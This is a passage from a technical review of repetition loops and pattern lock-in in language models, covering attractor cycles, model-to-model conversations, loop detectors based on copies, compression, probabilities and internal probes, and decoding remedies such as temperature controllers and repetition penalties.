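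Blocking every failed move almost eliminated exact repeats in the games, but the share of illegal moves fell only from 81 to 79 per cent because the models chose other illegal moves. They probably couldn't play the games well enough to find legal ones, even though a long run of illegal moves can look like lock-in.

Much larger models show signs of the same problem, but there are no comparable measurements. *Gemini 2.5* (2025), Google's technical report on that model family, describes an agent that played Pokémon. As its context grew well beyond 100,000 tokens, the agent tended to repeat actions from its history instead of making new plans. It did this even though the software summarised the history every 100 turns and a second copy of the model criticised the agent's play every 25 turns.

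The report calls this observation anecdotal. Long contexts also tend to coincide with difficult parts of the game, where an agent would repeat itself anyway. Giving the agent the same position with a short history would separate the effect of context length from the effect of difficulty.

*LLM-WikiRace Benchmark* (2026) has models try to get from one Wikipedia page to another by following links. In one example game, Gemini 3 noticed that its path had formed a loop and went on to reach the target. In another, it made the same choice at several steps and never got out of the loop.

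### Rewriting the same text

A pattern can also persist when its beginning is no longer in the model's input. In *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) had eight models paraphrase 1,000 English sentences over 15 rounds, with the model given only the latest version each time. The texts tended to alternate between two similar versions rather than move further and further from the original.

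The researchers measured this by comparing each version with the one two rounds earlier:

τ = 1 − average of d(Tᵢ, Tᵢ₋₂)

Here Tᵢ is the version after i rounds, and d is the share of characters that must change to turn one version into the other. A perfect two-step cycle gives τ = 1. GPT-4o scored 0.81 and the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 scored 0.60, so the texts still changed somewhat within the cycle.

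Wang and colleagues generated ten candidates in each round and kept the most probable one, which makes the process almost deterministic. Some kind of cycle is therefore expected, because a fully deterministic process with a finite number of possible texts must eventually return to an earlier text and then repeat. The cycle is surprisingly short, probably because when one text is a good paraphrase of another, the reverse is also true. As the rounds went on, consecutive versions became easier to predict from each other.

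When the prompt instead showed the last two versions and asked for something different from both, the cycle had three steps. Other reversible tasks, such as polishing a text or translating it back and forth, gave τ values between 0.65 and 0.87. The translation result is weak evidence, though, because the text returns to the same language every second round, which builds a two-step cycle into the task.

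Wang and colleagues tried several ways of breaking the cycle. It persisted when they switched randomly among four prompts and when they alternated among four models. Raising the temperature made the versions differ more, but the cycle continued until the text became nonsense. Prompting for more varied grammar lowered τ from 0.80 to 0.67.

They also edited 5 per cent of the text after every round. Replacing words with synonyms lowered τ only from 0.77 to 0.73, while swapping words lowered it to 0.62. The edits themselves account for some of this fall, because each one adds to the difference between versions.

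These results meet the test for an absorbing class better than the counts of headings and lists do, because the researchers measured both whether the text stayed in the cycle and attempts to move it out. They are also evidence against the early context as the cause. By the tenth round, the original sentence is gone and can affect the result only through the versions in between, so the cycle must come from the way the models paraphrase. The cycle continued when the models took turns, so they probably share many preferences, or the task itself produces the cycle.

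### Conversations between models

When two models talk to each other, each one's output becomes part of the other's context. In informal experiments published online in February 2026, two copies of the same model talked for 30 turns after being invited to discuss anything. The conversations developed differently depending on the model. Copies of GPT-5.2 tended to design procedures and frameworks. When asked to talk about climbing, they began normally but ended up repeating the same short lines about climbing grades to each other, so a loose pattern had turned into a verbatim loop.

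The habit also persisted despite an instruction not to design frameworks or decision trees. One GPT-5.2 conversation had produced a branching decision procedure by turn 22. This suggests a trained default, but the instruction may also make the behaviour more likely by putting the forbidden words into the context. When the instruction was combined with a request to talk about climbing, the conversation stayed on climbing in three runs, though it became very technical.

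Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, ran a more systematic study. Pairs of models debated 20 controversial topics for 20 turns, one in favour and the other against. Some pairs were two copies of the same model, and others combined two of seven different models. Ko and Geiping converted each reply into a list of 384 numbers representing its meaning and style, then subtracted the average for its topic to reduce the effect of the subject.

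Conversations between copies of the same model began in a similar region of this space, whichever model it was, and moved towards an area typical of that model. Some of the debates were repeated with three random seeds and moved to similar areas again. The areas also remained distinct when both copies had the neutral role of "discussant", so the instruction to argue for one side didn't cause the separation.

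One of the study's measures is weaker evidence than the repeated runs that the endings depend on the model. For each model, Ko and Geiping divided the average squared distance between its final replies and those of the nearest other model by the spread of its own replies. They treat any score above 1 as a sign that the models end in separate areas, and all the scores were between 1.5 and 4.1. But the score can't fall below 1, because the average squared distance between two groups always includes the spread within each group. Two models with identical sets of final replies would score 2, and four of the eight models compared scored less than that.

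The mixed pairs show how much a partner can change the outcome. Let s_A and s_B be the final replies of models A and B when each talks to a copy of itself, and let m be A's final reply when it talks to B. The pull towards the partner is

α = (m − s_A) · (s_B − s_A) / |s_B − s_A|²

An α of 0 means that A has not moved towards the partner's own ending at all, and an α of 1 means that it has moved all the way there. Average α ranged from 0.27 for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.67 for GPT-4.1 nano, so by this measure neither the model's default nor its partner fully determines the result.

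Random variation inflates these figures. If all three final replies were random draws from the same distribution, m would be as likely to lie nearer to s_A as to s_B, and α would average about 0.5 without any influence. The error is small when the two models' endings are far apart compared with this variation, but the variation was large for several of these models.

Another model scored the replies for traits such as flattery and agreement. Claude Haiku scored highest for commenting on the conversation itself, at 0.33 compared with 0.12 for the next highest model. Its partners also commented on the conversation more when talking to Claude Haiku than when talking to copies of themselves. Similarly, models that flattered their own copies a great deal tended to make their partners more flattering.

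Ko and Geiping also cite a 2025 Anthropic report on conversations between copies of Claude Opus 4. More than 90 per cent of the conversations moved from philosophy to mutual gratitude and then to exchanges of symbols with very few words. A rate this high shows that the ending is easy to reach, but not that it would be hard to leave if a user interrupted with a practical question.

### How much text it takes to leave

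Kaplanski (2026), in *Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops*, tested directly whether inserted text can make a run leave its pattern. In the main experiments, GPT-4o-mini repeatedly wrote a continuation and added it to the context, for 30 steps. At a chosen step, Kaplanski inserted 5 to 400 tokens of text that looked like a natural continuation but led elsewhere. Kaplanski then sorted the texts into clusters by content and compared each run with an undisturbed run from the same prompt.

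Inserting about 40 tokens was enough to make half of the runs end in a different cluster from their undisturbed partners. With larger insertions, the share levelled off at about 67 per cent. Random sampling alone made two undisturbed runs from the same prompt end in different clusters 35 per cent of the time, so the inserted text added at most about 32 percentage points.

A different ending also doesn't show that the insertion had a lasting effect. Kaplanski therefore counted runs that left their cluster immediately after the insertion and were still outside it at the end. With 400-token insertions, this happened in 36 per cent of runs. A stricter count, of runs still in the new cluster they had first moved to, stayed at around 16 per cent for insertions of every size.

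In these experiments, lasting escape stayed below half partly because the software kept only the latest 12,000 characters in the context, so at 600 characters per reply, the inserted text dropped out after about 20 steps. With the full history kept, about half of the runs left their original cluster for good after 400 tokens, and 75 to 80 per cent did after 1,500. By the stricter count, the share reached 51 per cent at 1,500 tokens, fell to 32 per cent at 2,000, and rose to 41 per cent at 3,000. Most of this dip disappeared when Kaplanski let the runs continue for another 50 steps.

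The limited history also helps to separate the possible causes. The software removes the oldest text first, so everything from before the insertion disappears before the insertion does. If a run returns to its original cluster after the earlier text is gone, that text can't be the direct cause. Either the replies in between still contained the old theme, or the model's defaults lead back to it.

Escape also depended on whether the software saved the inserted text. In another set-up, each reply replaced the whole context. A saved insertion became the new context, which guaranteed a different outcome, so almost every insertion seemed to work. When the software showed the model the insertion for one step without saving it, only 12 to 32 per cent of runs switched.

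The runs don't seem to have entered a strictly absorbing class. They resisted short interruptions, but a long enough one moved most of them permanently, provided that it stayed in the context. The clusters are also broad and based on subject, so a run could change its subject and keep its style or its tendency to make mistakes. The main results come from one model, though Kaplanski repeated some of the experiments with GPT-4.1 nano.

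### Early context or trained defaults

If the early context holds a pattern in place, different openings should lead to different endings. If trained defaults are responsible, a model should reach much the same ending from different openings, and different models should reach different endings from the same one. An experiment can separate these explanations by changing one thing and keeping the rest the same:

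| What the researchers change | Result if the early context is responsible | Result if trained defaults are responsible |
|---|---|---|
| The opening, with the same model | The ending changes | The ending stays the same |
| The model, with the same opening | The ending stays much the same | The ending changes |
| The earlier turns, with the same model and task | The pattern changes | The pattern continues |
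| The model, partway through a settled text | The pattern continues | The new model's habits take over |

The first comparison works only if the openings are really different. The informal experiments with pairs of models used five openings, but all five were versions of the same invitation to talk freely. If a model ends in the same way after each, the cause could be a default or the kind of conversation that such an invitation starts. Ko and Geiping's 20 topics are a better test, but all 20 were controversial issues. Requests for a cooking lesson, a chess game or a bug report would test the defaults more severely.

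Editing the earlier turns is the clearest way to test whether early context causes a pattern to persist, because the model and the task stay the same. Such edits support self-conditioning in models that don't reason first. The results for repeated actions are mixed. Seeing a failed action in the record makes the model more likely to take that action if it wouldn't have chosen it otherwise, but less likely if it would have. An agent's own mistakes seem to come more from what it would choose by default than from the record, at least in small models under greedy decoding.

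The most direct way to test whether a settled text keeps any model that continues it in the same pattern is to change the model partway through. Pipis and colleagues did this with reasoning loops, and their stronger model escaped the loop in one text but not in another. The paraphrasing experiments switched models at random, but the models may share the same preferences. In Ko and Geiping's mixed debates, the partner stayed throughout, so it kept influencing the text after the early turns. Replacing Claude Haiku with a second copy of GPT-4.1 nano after ten turns would show whether Haiku's style lasted through the remaining ten.

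The two explanations also overlap, because training determines how strongly a model follows its context. Gumaan measured this in the games with five versions of the same OLMo 2 model from different stages of training. Before any instruction tuning, a record that a move had failed raised that move's log-probability by 0.52 per token. Supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns from example answers, had little influence on this effect. The next stage, which trains the model to prefer better answers over worse ones, reduced it to 0.12, too small to distinguish from zero.

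The informal experiments with a newer OLMo model support the same conclusion. After supervised fine-tuning, copies of the model mostly exchanged the same polite phrases, but after preference training they wrote tutorials and stories that progressed. A tendency to continue whatever is in the context may therefore be a default that a model acquires in its first stage of training and partly loses later.

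## Detecting a loop, and seeing one coming

Researchers use different rules to detect loops automatically, and these rules give different answers for many texts. Some use only the words, while others use the model's probabilities or the values inside the network.

### Counting copies

Pipis and colleagues count a text as looping if any 30-token sequence occurs in it at least 20 times. Chen and Wang look for a span of at least 4 tokens that occurs at least 5 times in a row and covers at least 60 tokens. The table applies both rules to invented outputs. The "check" sentence is "Wait, let me check that again.", which has eight tokens if each word and punctuation mark counts as one.

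| Output | 30 tokens, 20 times | 5 times in a row, 60 tokens | Is the model stuck? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The check sentence 10 times in a row | No | Yes | Yes |
| The check sentence 30 times in a row | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The same 30 copies, numbered 1 to 30 | No | No | Yes |
| 30 paraphrases of the check sentence | No | No | Yes |
| A 40-token paragraph 20 times, with a new sentence after each copy | Yes | No | Probably |
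| A 12-token sentence 8 times, as the user asked | No | Yes | No |
| A correct table with 30 identical 8-token rows | Yes | Yes | No |

The 30-token rule is slow to detect short loop units. The check sentence has to appear 23 times before any 30-token sequence has occurred 20 times, even though these sequences may overlap. Chen and Wang's rule detects the loop at the eighth copy, but it misses the returning paragraph because its copies aren't adjacent.

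Neither rule detects a loop whose copies are numbered, because no two copies are identical. The detector in *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?* has a separate category for numbered lists that collapse. It also checks the visible characters and reports a loop if a unit of 8 to 120 characters occurs at least four times in a row at the end of the output. This covers exact repeats that don't form a regular cycle of 5 to 40 tokens. None of these checks detects paraphrased repeats.

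Requested repetition causes the opposite problem, because a correct answer can meet the definition of a loop. Some of Chen and Wang's own test prompts ask for a sentence five or eight times, or for a chorus after every verse. A rule that uses only the output can't take the user's request into account.

The choice of thresholds also affects published loop rates. In 1,780 texts written with default samplers, Chen and Wang found 309 loops when they required 3 copies and 30 tokens, 233 with their usual rule, and 169 when they required 10 copies and 150 tokens. Loop rates from studies with different rules are therefore hard to compare.

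Measuring how much of a text consists of recurring sequences doesn't work well for detecting loops in mathematics, because correct solutions keep restating the same expressions. In *Calibrated e-CUSUM Decoding for Quantized Reasoning Models*, Ettifouri, Belfatmi and colleagues (2026) report that this share exceeds 60 per cent even for correct answers. They instead measure the longest block that repeats back to back, as a share of the text.

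### Measuring repetition by compression

Compression can measure repetition without anyone having to specify the length of the repeated unit. Programs in the Lempel–Ziv family replace any stretch of text that has occurred before with a short reference to the earlier copy. A 40-character sentence repeated 100 times takes little more space than one copy, because the rest becomes an instruction to go back 40 characters and copy 3,960. A monitor could compress the last few thousand characters at regular intervals and raise an alarm when the compressed size drops sharply. Numbered copies would still compress well, since only the numbers are new. The monitor could miss a loop of paraphrases, which would compress less well, and could raise a false alarm on a correct table, which might compress as well as a loop.

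*Repeated Sequences Reveal Gaps between Large Language Models and Natural Language* (Tanaka-Ishii, 2026) uses a related idea to compare repetition in human and machine writing at many lengths. The method counts all the blocks of m consecutive characters in a text, then subtracts the number of distinct blocks. For m = 2, "banana" contains the five blocks ba, an, na, an and na. Three are distinct, so there are two repeats. In *The Hermit of Far End*, a novel of about 590,000 characters, some blocks of nearly 60 characters occur more than once. In a shuffled copy, repeats disappear at much shorter lengths.

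The number of repeats depends heavily on the length of the text, so Tanaka-Ishii turns to a form of entropy:

H₂(m) = −log₂ Σ p(w)²

Here p(w) is the share of blocks identical to w, and the sum is the chance that two blocks picked at random are the same. A perfect loop with a 20-character unit has at most 20 different blocks of any given length, so H₂ can't exceed log₂ 20, or about 4.3 bits. In ordinary text, H₂ keeps rising with m. Tanaka-Ishii describes the rise with an exponent, which is higher when the variety of blocks grows faster with their length.

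The study compared 100 long texts from each of four OpenAI models with human texts of similar length, mostly novels. The average exponent for human texts stayed about the same across average lengths from 35,000 to 594,000 characters. For the models it rose from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-5, and both GPT-5-mini and GPT-5 were well above the human level. Texts from these two models seem to reuse earlier wording less than human texts do, which is the opposite of looping. Tanaka-Ishii links the rise to model size, but the four models also differ in age and training. The measure needs a long, finished text, so it can show differences between kinds of writing but not when a loop begins.

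### Watching the probabilities

A model is very confident inside a loop, so a monitor could watch its probabilities instead of its words. Ettifouri and colleagues show why one tempting version of this fails. It keeps a running sum of

D = ln p + H

where p is the probability of the token that the sampler picked, and H is the entropy, the average of −ln p over all the tokens it could have picked. Suppose three tokens have probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, which gives H = 1.04. Picking the first token gives D = 0.35, and picking either of the others gives −0.35. Each result occurs half the time, so the average is zero.

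The average is always zero if the sampler draws from the same probabilities used in the formula. The sum therefore drifts at random and doesn't show whether the text is good. In a confident loop, ln p and H are both close to zero, so the sum hardly moves. On artificial token streams, an alarm based on the sum went off for 63 per cent of the healthy streams but only 42 per cent of the confident loops.

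Ettifouri and colleagues conclude that token log-probability is the wrong quantity to monitor. Their argument rules out this sum, but not every use of probabilities. Duan and colleagues observed that entropy on its own drops towards zero in a loop, so a monitor could look for a long run of almost certain tokens. It would also flag quotations and standard passages of code, which are just as predictable.

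Their replacement combines probabilities with a direct check for repetition. It works in three steps:

1. Each new token gets a score between 0 and 1, a = min(1, 0.7r + 0.3u). Here r measures how much of the recent text consists of recurring sequences, and u measures how far entropy has jumped above its recent level.
2. The program updates a running total, S = max(0, previous S + ln(1 + λ(a − μ))). The baseline μ represents healthy text, and λ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how strongly each token counts.
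3. The alarm goes off when S reaches a threshold.

The total rises only when the score is above the baseline. Because the total can't fall below zero, a long opening without a loop doesn't delay the alarm if one starts later.

Suppose λ is 0.5 and the threshold is 3. In a word-for-word loop, r is 1 and u is 0, so the score is 0.7. With a baseline of 0.41, each token adds 0.135 to the total, and the alarm goes off after 23 tokens. Healthy text scored 0.23 on average, which would lower the total by 0.094 per token.

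Ettifouri and colleagues first used a baseline of 0.15. At that baseline, healthy text in the same example adds 0.039 per token to the total and sets off the alarm after 77 tokens. The real monitor raised alarms on 93 to 95 per cent of texts. They then chose 0.41 because 90 per cent of the scores in correct, finished texts were below it. Uncertainty contributes at most 0.3 to the score, so at this new baseline it can't raise the total by itself, and the calibrated alarm mainly detects repetition.

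The formula comes from the mathematics of betting. Without the floor at zero, the chance of healthy text ever reaching a threshold of ln 20 (about 3) would be at most 5 per cent, provided its expected score never exceeded the baseline. The floor removes this guarantee, and real text doesn't reliably meet the condition on the expected score. The measured false alarm rate was about 20 per cent.

The test used 100 school mathematics problems and a version of R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B with weights stored in four bits. The calibrated alarm went off on 46 per cent of the failed texts, and 61 per cent of its alarms were correct. Random alarms would have been correct 38 per cent of the time. But only one of the 100 texts contained a severe loop, and far more often the model rambled until it ran out of tokens, so the test is weak evidence of how well the alarm detects loops. Ettifouri and colleagues also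 didn't strictly separate the texts for calibration from those for testing. Acting on the alarms made texts 28 per cent longer on average, although that figure seems to come from the first, uncalibrated version of the alarm.

### Reading the network's internal values

Xie, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Word Salad Chopper*, trained a detector that also covers near-copies. They split chains of thought into paragraphs at blank lines and used an embedding model, which converts a text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, to compare each paragraph with up to 100 earlier ones. They counted a paragraph as repetition if its similarity to an earlier one was at least 0.99. This threshold allows small changes of wording but probably excludes most paraphrases.

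Running an embedding model during generation would be too slow, so they used it only to label training data from 1,000 questions. They trained a linear classifier to predict the labels from the output of the network's last layer at each blank line. For R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, the classifier labelled 90 to 94 per cent of paragraphs correctly at temperature 0 and 78 to 94 per cent at 0.6, depending on the set of problems.

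The detector takes about 5 milliseconds to make a prediction, while the model takes 39 to generate a token. An average paragraph has 32 tokens, so Xie and colleagues estimate that the detector adds 0.4 per cent to the running time, or almost nothing if it runs in parallel. The detector has to be trained separately for each model.

The classifier detects loops that are already under way. In one text, its score, which runs from 0 to 1, was practically zero when the model wrote "But when I added step-by-step, I got 9997." The score was still 0.00004 when an almost identical sentence appeared 46 paragraphs later, and it reached 1.00 for a similar statement at paragraph 430. The experiment shows only that a classifier can detect repetition from the models' internal values, although Xie and colleagues describe the models as "self-aware" when they are stuck.

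In the training data, Xie and colleagues labelled everything after several consecutive repeated paragraphs as repetition, as if a model never recovered from a loop. This was nearly true for a set of graduate-level science questions at temperature 0, where 96 per cent of the later paragraphs met the similarity test. For AIME problems at temperature 0.6, only 14 per cent did.

Some alarms therefore stop the model when it would have gone on to reach the right answer. When Xie and colleagues cut off texts at the alarm and did nothing more, accuracy on school mathematics at temperature 0.6 fell from 90 to 78 per cent.

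Farid used a measure that needs no training and marks every pair of positions in a text where the network's final internal values are nearly the same. In a loop, the marks form long diagonal lines, because each position matches the corresponding one in the next copy. For GPT-2, the median share of marks on such lines was 0.67 at temperature 0.3, 0.32 at 0.9 and 0.17 at 1.6. Coherent text also produces some lines, so a detector would need a threshold. Comparing every pair of positions also takes a lot of computation in a long text.

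### Warnings before the first copy

Detecting a loop after ten copies is too late to prevent it, but can avoid using up the remaining tokens. *Detection Is Not Early Warning* (2026) tests detection and early warning separately. Every method it compared flagged at least 81 per cent of the failed texts. But measures of repetition rose only after the loop had completed its first cycle, and measures of confidence rose only once the tokens began to repeat that cycle.

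Probes, which are classifiers that read a model's internal values, gave the earliest warnings. On the Apertus and Llama models, only probes warned early in more than half of the cases. No other method did much better than alarms at random times.

Comparing a monitor with random alarms is important because one that goes off often will sometimes do so before a loop by chance. If alarms occur at random about once every 1,000 tokens, about half of loops will have an alarm in the 700 tokens before they start.

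Chance probably also accounts for some of the early warnings that Duan and colleagues report. For R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, their method caught 76 per cent of loops early, on average about 1,870 tokens ahead, but it also raised alarms on 28 per cent of normal texts. If accidental alarms are equally likely in looping texts, the method detected real warning signs in about 67 per cent of them.

Farid cites *Uncovering Uncontrolled Repetition through Residual Stream Dynamics* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) as evidence that a loop appears inside the network before it becomes visible in the output. In this study, "early" mainly refers to the first layers of the network, not to an earlier point in the text. Each layer adds its result to a vector at each position, called the residual stream. The method starts from a finished output, finds the sequence that repeats, and compares what each layer adds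 from one copy to the next, so it can't give advance warning of a loop.

The study is still relevant to false alarms. In the loops, the measure pointed to layers 0 to 3, while in normal text it pointed to layers 9 to 18. Text with legitimate repetition looked much like other normal text, so internal values might help to distinguish a loop from a requested list of copies. However, Zhang and colleagues produced the loops with attacks, including optimised prompts and images, so some of the difference may come from these unusual inputs rather than from the loops.

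### When an early alarm is worth having

Waiting for more evidence reduces false alarms but shortens the warning. Duan and colleagues also tested their method on the same R1-Distill model with a single sentence above the threshold, instead of several, setting off the alarm. It then caught 84 per cent of loops early, up from 76 per cent, and the average lead grew to about 2,270 tokens, but false alarms rose from 28 to 40 per cent.

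The value of an early alarm depends on how common loops are and what the program does next. If one in 20 texts loops, the stricter version of the method raises seven false alarms for every loop it catches early. Each early catch saves about 1,870 tokens compared with stopping the loop at its first copy, so the alarms use more tokens than they save if each false one leads to more than about 270 tokens of rewriting. Early alarms could still be worthwhile if a model is easier to redirect before its context fills with copies.

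A simple text rule takes almost no compute and works on commercial models whose internal values are hidden. It can run continuously, with the survival probability calculated only after an alarm to estimate how long the loop is likely to last. The best number of copies to wait for depends on the task, since ten identical lines are suspicious in an essay but may be correct in a table.

### Why pattern lock-in is harder to spot

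A detector for pattern lock-in can't rely on finding exact copies, and the form of a text can mislead it. In one of Xie and colleagues' examples, the detector stopped a model at paragraph 318 while the model was trying values of k one after another. The paragraphs had the same form, but each tested a new case. Some problems can legitimately be solved by working through cases, and the form of the text doesn't show whether the next case will give the answer.

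Detecting other patterns requires knowledge from outside the text. A program can easily compare an agent's action with one that failed earlier, but Gumaan's game-playing models often replaced one illegal move with another, and detecting that requires knowing the rules of the game. In the running-total task, every wrong answer was a different number, so a monitor would have to do the additions itself to notice that errors were becoming more common.

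A repeated style is even harder to detect, because there may be no wrong answer to find. If ten replies are all lists, a program can't tell from the replies alone whether the first list influenced the rest. It could send the latest request again without the earlier replies and check whether the model still writes a list. The result of one comparison might be due to chance, so the program would need several, and each requires the model to write another answer.

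## Breaking a loop while the model is writing

When a detector finds a loop, the program can stop the model, but the user then gets an unfinished answer. To let the model continue without retraining it, the program can change how randomly the model picks tokens, the tokens' scores or the context. Some of these remedies apply only after a loop is detected, while others, including most penalties, apply to every token from the start.

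### Changing the temperature

The simplest remedy is to choose a suitable fixed temperature. DeepSeek-R1's developers recommend 0.5 to 0.7, partly to prevent endless repetition, and Qwen3's recommend 0.6 when the model reasons before answering. Farid tested the smallest Qwen3 model at several temperatures on 18 school mathematics problems, with a limit of 1,024 tokens. The model answered 28 per cent correctly at 0.2, 61 per cent at 0.6 and 22 per cent at 1.0. None of the texts contained an exact loop, but at 0.2 the model kept returning to the same step in slightly different words, and 13 of the 18 texts ran out of tokens. The sample is too small to establish the best temperature precisely.

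A fixed temperature also affects the parts of a text where nothing is wrong. Farid therefore built three controllers for GPT-2 that adjust the sampling as the text develops.

The heating controller acts when the text ends in several copies of the same block. It calculates the lowest temperature that would give a 90 per cent chance of leaving the loop within one copy, and samples at that temperature, capped at 1.5, for the length of one copy before returning to the base temperature. At a base temperature of 0.3, this reduced the share of texts that ended in a loop from 68 to 6 per cent. The share of other texts rose from 32 to 94 per cent, but with or without the controller, nearly all of them reused far more four-token sequences than human writing does.

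Rollback deletes the loop back to its first token, forbids that token at that position and samples again. At a temperature of 0.5, it removed every exact loop, but 91 per cent of the texts were still repetitive.

The feedback controller adjusts the temperature after every token:

new T = T + 0.05 × (rep − 0.02) − 0.01 × max(0, s − 3)

Here rep is the share of four-token sequences in the last 32 tokens that had already occurred, and s is the average of −ln p over those tokens, where p is each token's probability at temperature 1. The controller keeps T between 0.4 and 1.1. In an established loop, rep is 1 and s is close to zero, so T rises by 0.049 per token and goes from 0.4 to 0.8 in about eight tokens. If the text becomes so improbable that s exceeds 3, the last term lowers T again.

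This controller found the right temperature range by itself, but its share of coherent texts varied from 21 to 83 per cent between test runs. With a fixed temperature of 0.8, 82 per cent of texts were coherent. Farid had also tuned the controller by hand on three of the 40 test prompts, and without those prompts its best result was also 82 per cent.

Farid concludes that the controllers fail because they change the noise, while the repeated text in the context keeps the loop going. This explains heating well, since heating leaves all the copies in place, but it is less convincing for rollback, which deletes them. At temperature 0.5, GPT-2 mostly writes repetitive text even when it doesn't loop, so sampling again at that temperature would produce more of it.

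### Penalties on tokens

A penalty lowers the logits of tokens that have already appeared, before the sampler picks one. Most software offers some of the following:

- A presence penalty subtracts a fixed amount from every token that has appeared at least once.
- A frequency penalty subtracts an amount for each time the token has appeared.
- A multiplicative penalty, usually called the repetition penalty, divides positive logits by a number such as 1.1 and multiplies negative ones by it.

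N-gram blocking is stricter and forbids any token that would complete a sequence of n tokens for a second time.

Chen and Wang show that whether a penalty breaks a locked loop depends on whether it keeps growing. Top-p sampling at 0.9 locks a position when the loop's token has a probability of at least 0.9, or log-odds of 2.2. A penalty of 2 lowers the token's log-odds by at most 2, so the position still locks if they were at least 4.2 before the penalty, a probability of 0.985. A penalty of 3 raises this threshold to 0.9945. Self-reinforcement often pushes the probability past these levels, so a penalty with a fixed limit may only delay the lock.

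A presence penalty of 1 combined with top-p left 77 to 100 per cent of loop units locked in ten of the eleven models measured. In the other, the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2, it left 19 per cent locked.

A frequency penalty can grow without limit if it counts over the whole context. Suppose the loop's token occurs once per copy and its log-odds are 6 above the lock threshold. A penalty of 0.1 per appearance then makes another token possible after about 60 copies. That token must be new to the context, because the penalty also applies to tokens that have already appeared. Chen and Wang prove that the loop is certain to end if, at some position, the penalty minus ln(q/r) grows without limit, where q is the probability of the loop's token and r is the total probability of all unseen tokens.

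This guarantee no longer holds when the penalty counts only recent tokens. By default, llama.cpp counts the last 64 tokens, so a token that occurs once in a 16-token loop unit never has a count above four. At 0.5 per appearance, its penalty never exceeds 2, however long the loop lasts. With this setting, 56 to 99 per cent of loop units stayed locked in the same ten models. When the penalty counted tokens over the whole context, no loop unit in any model was locked at the end of the measurement.

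A penalty that grows without limit causes a different problem, because common words and punctuation also accumulate penalties. *Lempel-Ziv Penalty* (Ginart, Kodali and colleagues, 2025) shows the reasoning model QwQ-32B working on a competition problem with greedy decoding and a frequency penalty of 0.3. The model repeated one token until its penalty became too large, then started repeating another. The penalty had gradually ruled out the ordinary tokens that a long text needs.

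Chen and Wang found a similar trade-off at a lower setting. With a frequency penalty of 0.1 over 4,096 tokens, 7 of Llama-3.1-8B's 360 structured texts looped to the length limit, down from 54 without the penalty. But the model produced only 43 per cent of the different items the prompts requested, down from 66 per cent.

### A penalty that depends on an arbitrary zero

The multiplicative penalty has its own flaw. Probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, but the penalty treats logits above and below zero differently. Suppose a repeated token has a logit of 10 and a new token has a logit of 8. A penalty of 1.3 lowers the repeated token's logit to 7.7, so greedy decoding picks the new token. If all logits were 9 lower, the probabilities before the penalty would be the same, but the two tokens would have logits of 1 and −1. The penalty would lower the repeated token's logit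 only to 0.77, so greedy decoding would still pick it.

In *Gauge dependence and structured-output corruption in sign-branched repetition penalties*, Hollows (2026) measured the effect by shifting the logits of five models up or down by 5. The shift changed nothing without a penalty, but with a penalty of 1.3, 58 to 96 per cent of the greedy tokens differed between the two versions. Most of these differences follow from an earlier one, since texts rarely match again after they diverge. In four of the five models, though, the typical text had already diverged by the tenth token.

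The same multiplicative penalty can be mild in one model and extreme in another, because models' logits lie in different ranges. In the smallest GPT-2, the most probable token has a median logit of about −161, although this varies widely between positions. Multiplying −161 by 1.2 lowers it by 32, which practically bans the token. This may explain why a penalty of 1.2 removed the loops and repetition in Farid's GPT-2 texts but made 73 per cent of them incoherent.

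The damage is easiest to see in structured output, which has to repeat brackets, commas and quotation marks. Hollows asked a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 coding model for JSON, a common format for data records, in 200 real-world layouts. Without a penalty, 97 per cent of the outputs were valid. This fell to 95.5 per cent with a penalty of 1.1, and to 23 per cent with a penalty of 1.3.

The formula explains why the fall can be so steep. If a closing bracket has a logit of 20, a penalty of 1.1 lowers it to 18.2, so an unpenalised alternative overtakes it only if it was originally less than 1.8 behind. A penalty of 1.3 lowers the bracket to 15.4, so any alternative less than 4.6 behind overtakes it. A short window doesn't necessarily help. With a penalty of 1.3, validity in llama.cpp was 29 per cent over a long window and 12 per cent over the default 64 tokens, where the most recent punctuation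 takes up more of the window.

Applying the penalty to log-probabilities instead of logits removes the dependence on where zero is, because log-probabilities don't change when all the logits shift together. In Hollows' test, this restored validity to 97 per cent at a penalty of 1.3. But it weakens the penalty where a loop is strongest. If the loop's token has a probability of 0.99 and the best unseen alternative has 0.005, greedy decoding switches only at a penalty above about 527. A subtractive penalty avoids both problems, since it doesn't depend on where zero is and lowers the score of a high-probability token by as much as any other.

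A mild multiplicative penalty can still help. In Chen and Wang's tests on Qwen3-4B, a penalty of 1.1 over 4,096 tokens reduced the number of texts that looped until the length limit from 59 to 22. The share of valid JSON outputs rose from 27 to 51 per cent, presumably because fewer got stuck before finishing.

### Penalties on sequences

A loop repeats a sequence, so a penalty can leave common tokens alone and act only when the next token would continue a copy of earlier text. The Lempel–Ziv penalty does this by calculating how much each candidate token would add to the length of the compressed text. In the version that Ginart and colleagues use, a match of length L that lies D tokens back takes log₂ L + log₂ D + 1 bits to encode, and a token without a match takes log₂ V + 1 bits, where V is the vocabulary size.

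Suppose, in a simplified example, that the last eight tokens copy a passage from 64 tokens earlier. A token that continues the copy lengthens the match from eight to nine, which adds 0.17 bits. With a vocabulary of 65,536 tokens, a token that has not appeared before adds 17 bits. The method multiplies each token's added bits by a strength setting and adds the result to that token's logit, so unpredictable tokens become more likely relative to those that continue the copy.

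Ginart and colleagues report that open reasoning models with this penalty could use greedy decoding without loops or loss of capability, whereas the frequency and multiplicative penalties left loops in up to 4 per cent of texts or more. The window and the passage that the method compresses both have a fixed length, so this penalty also has an upper limit. By Chen and Wang's argument, the penalty should therefore raise the threshold for a lock but not rule locks out. The limit does no harm if it is larger than any gap that occurs in practice.

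DRY, short for "Don't Repeat Yourself", is a widely used penalty of this kind. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann proposed it in 2024, and it is now part of llama.cpp and other programs for running models locally. For each candidate token, it looks for an earlier passage that matches the end of the context and continues with that token. If the longest match has n tokens, with n at least 2, the default penalty is

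0.8 × 1.75^(n − 2)

This is 0.8 for a match of two tokens, 4.3 for five and 70 for ten.

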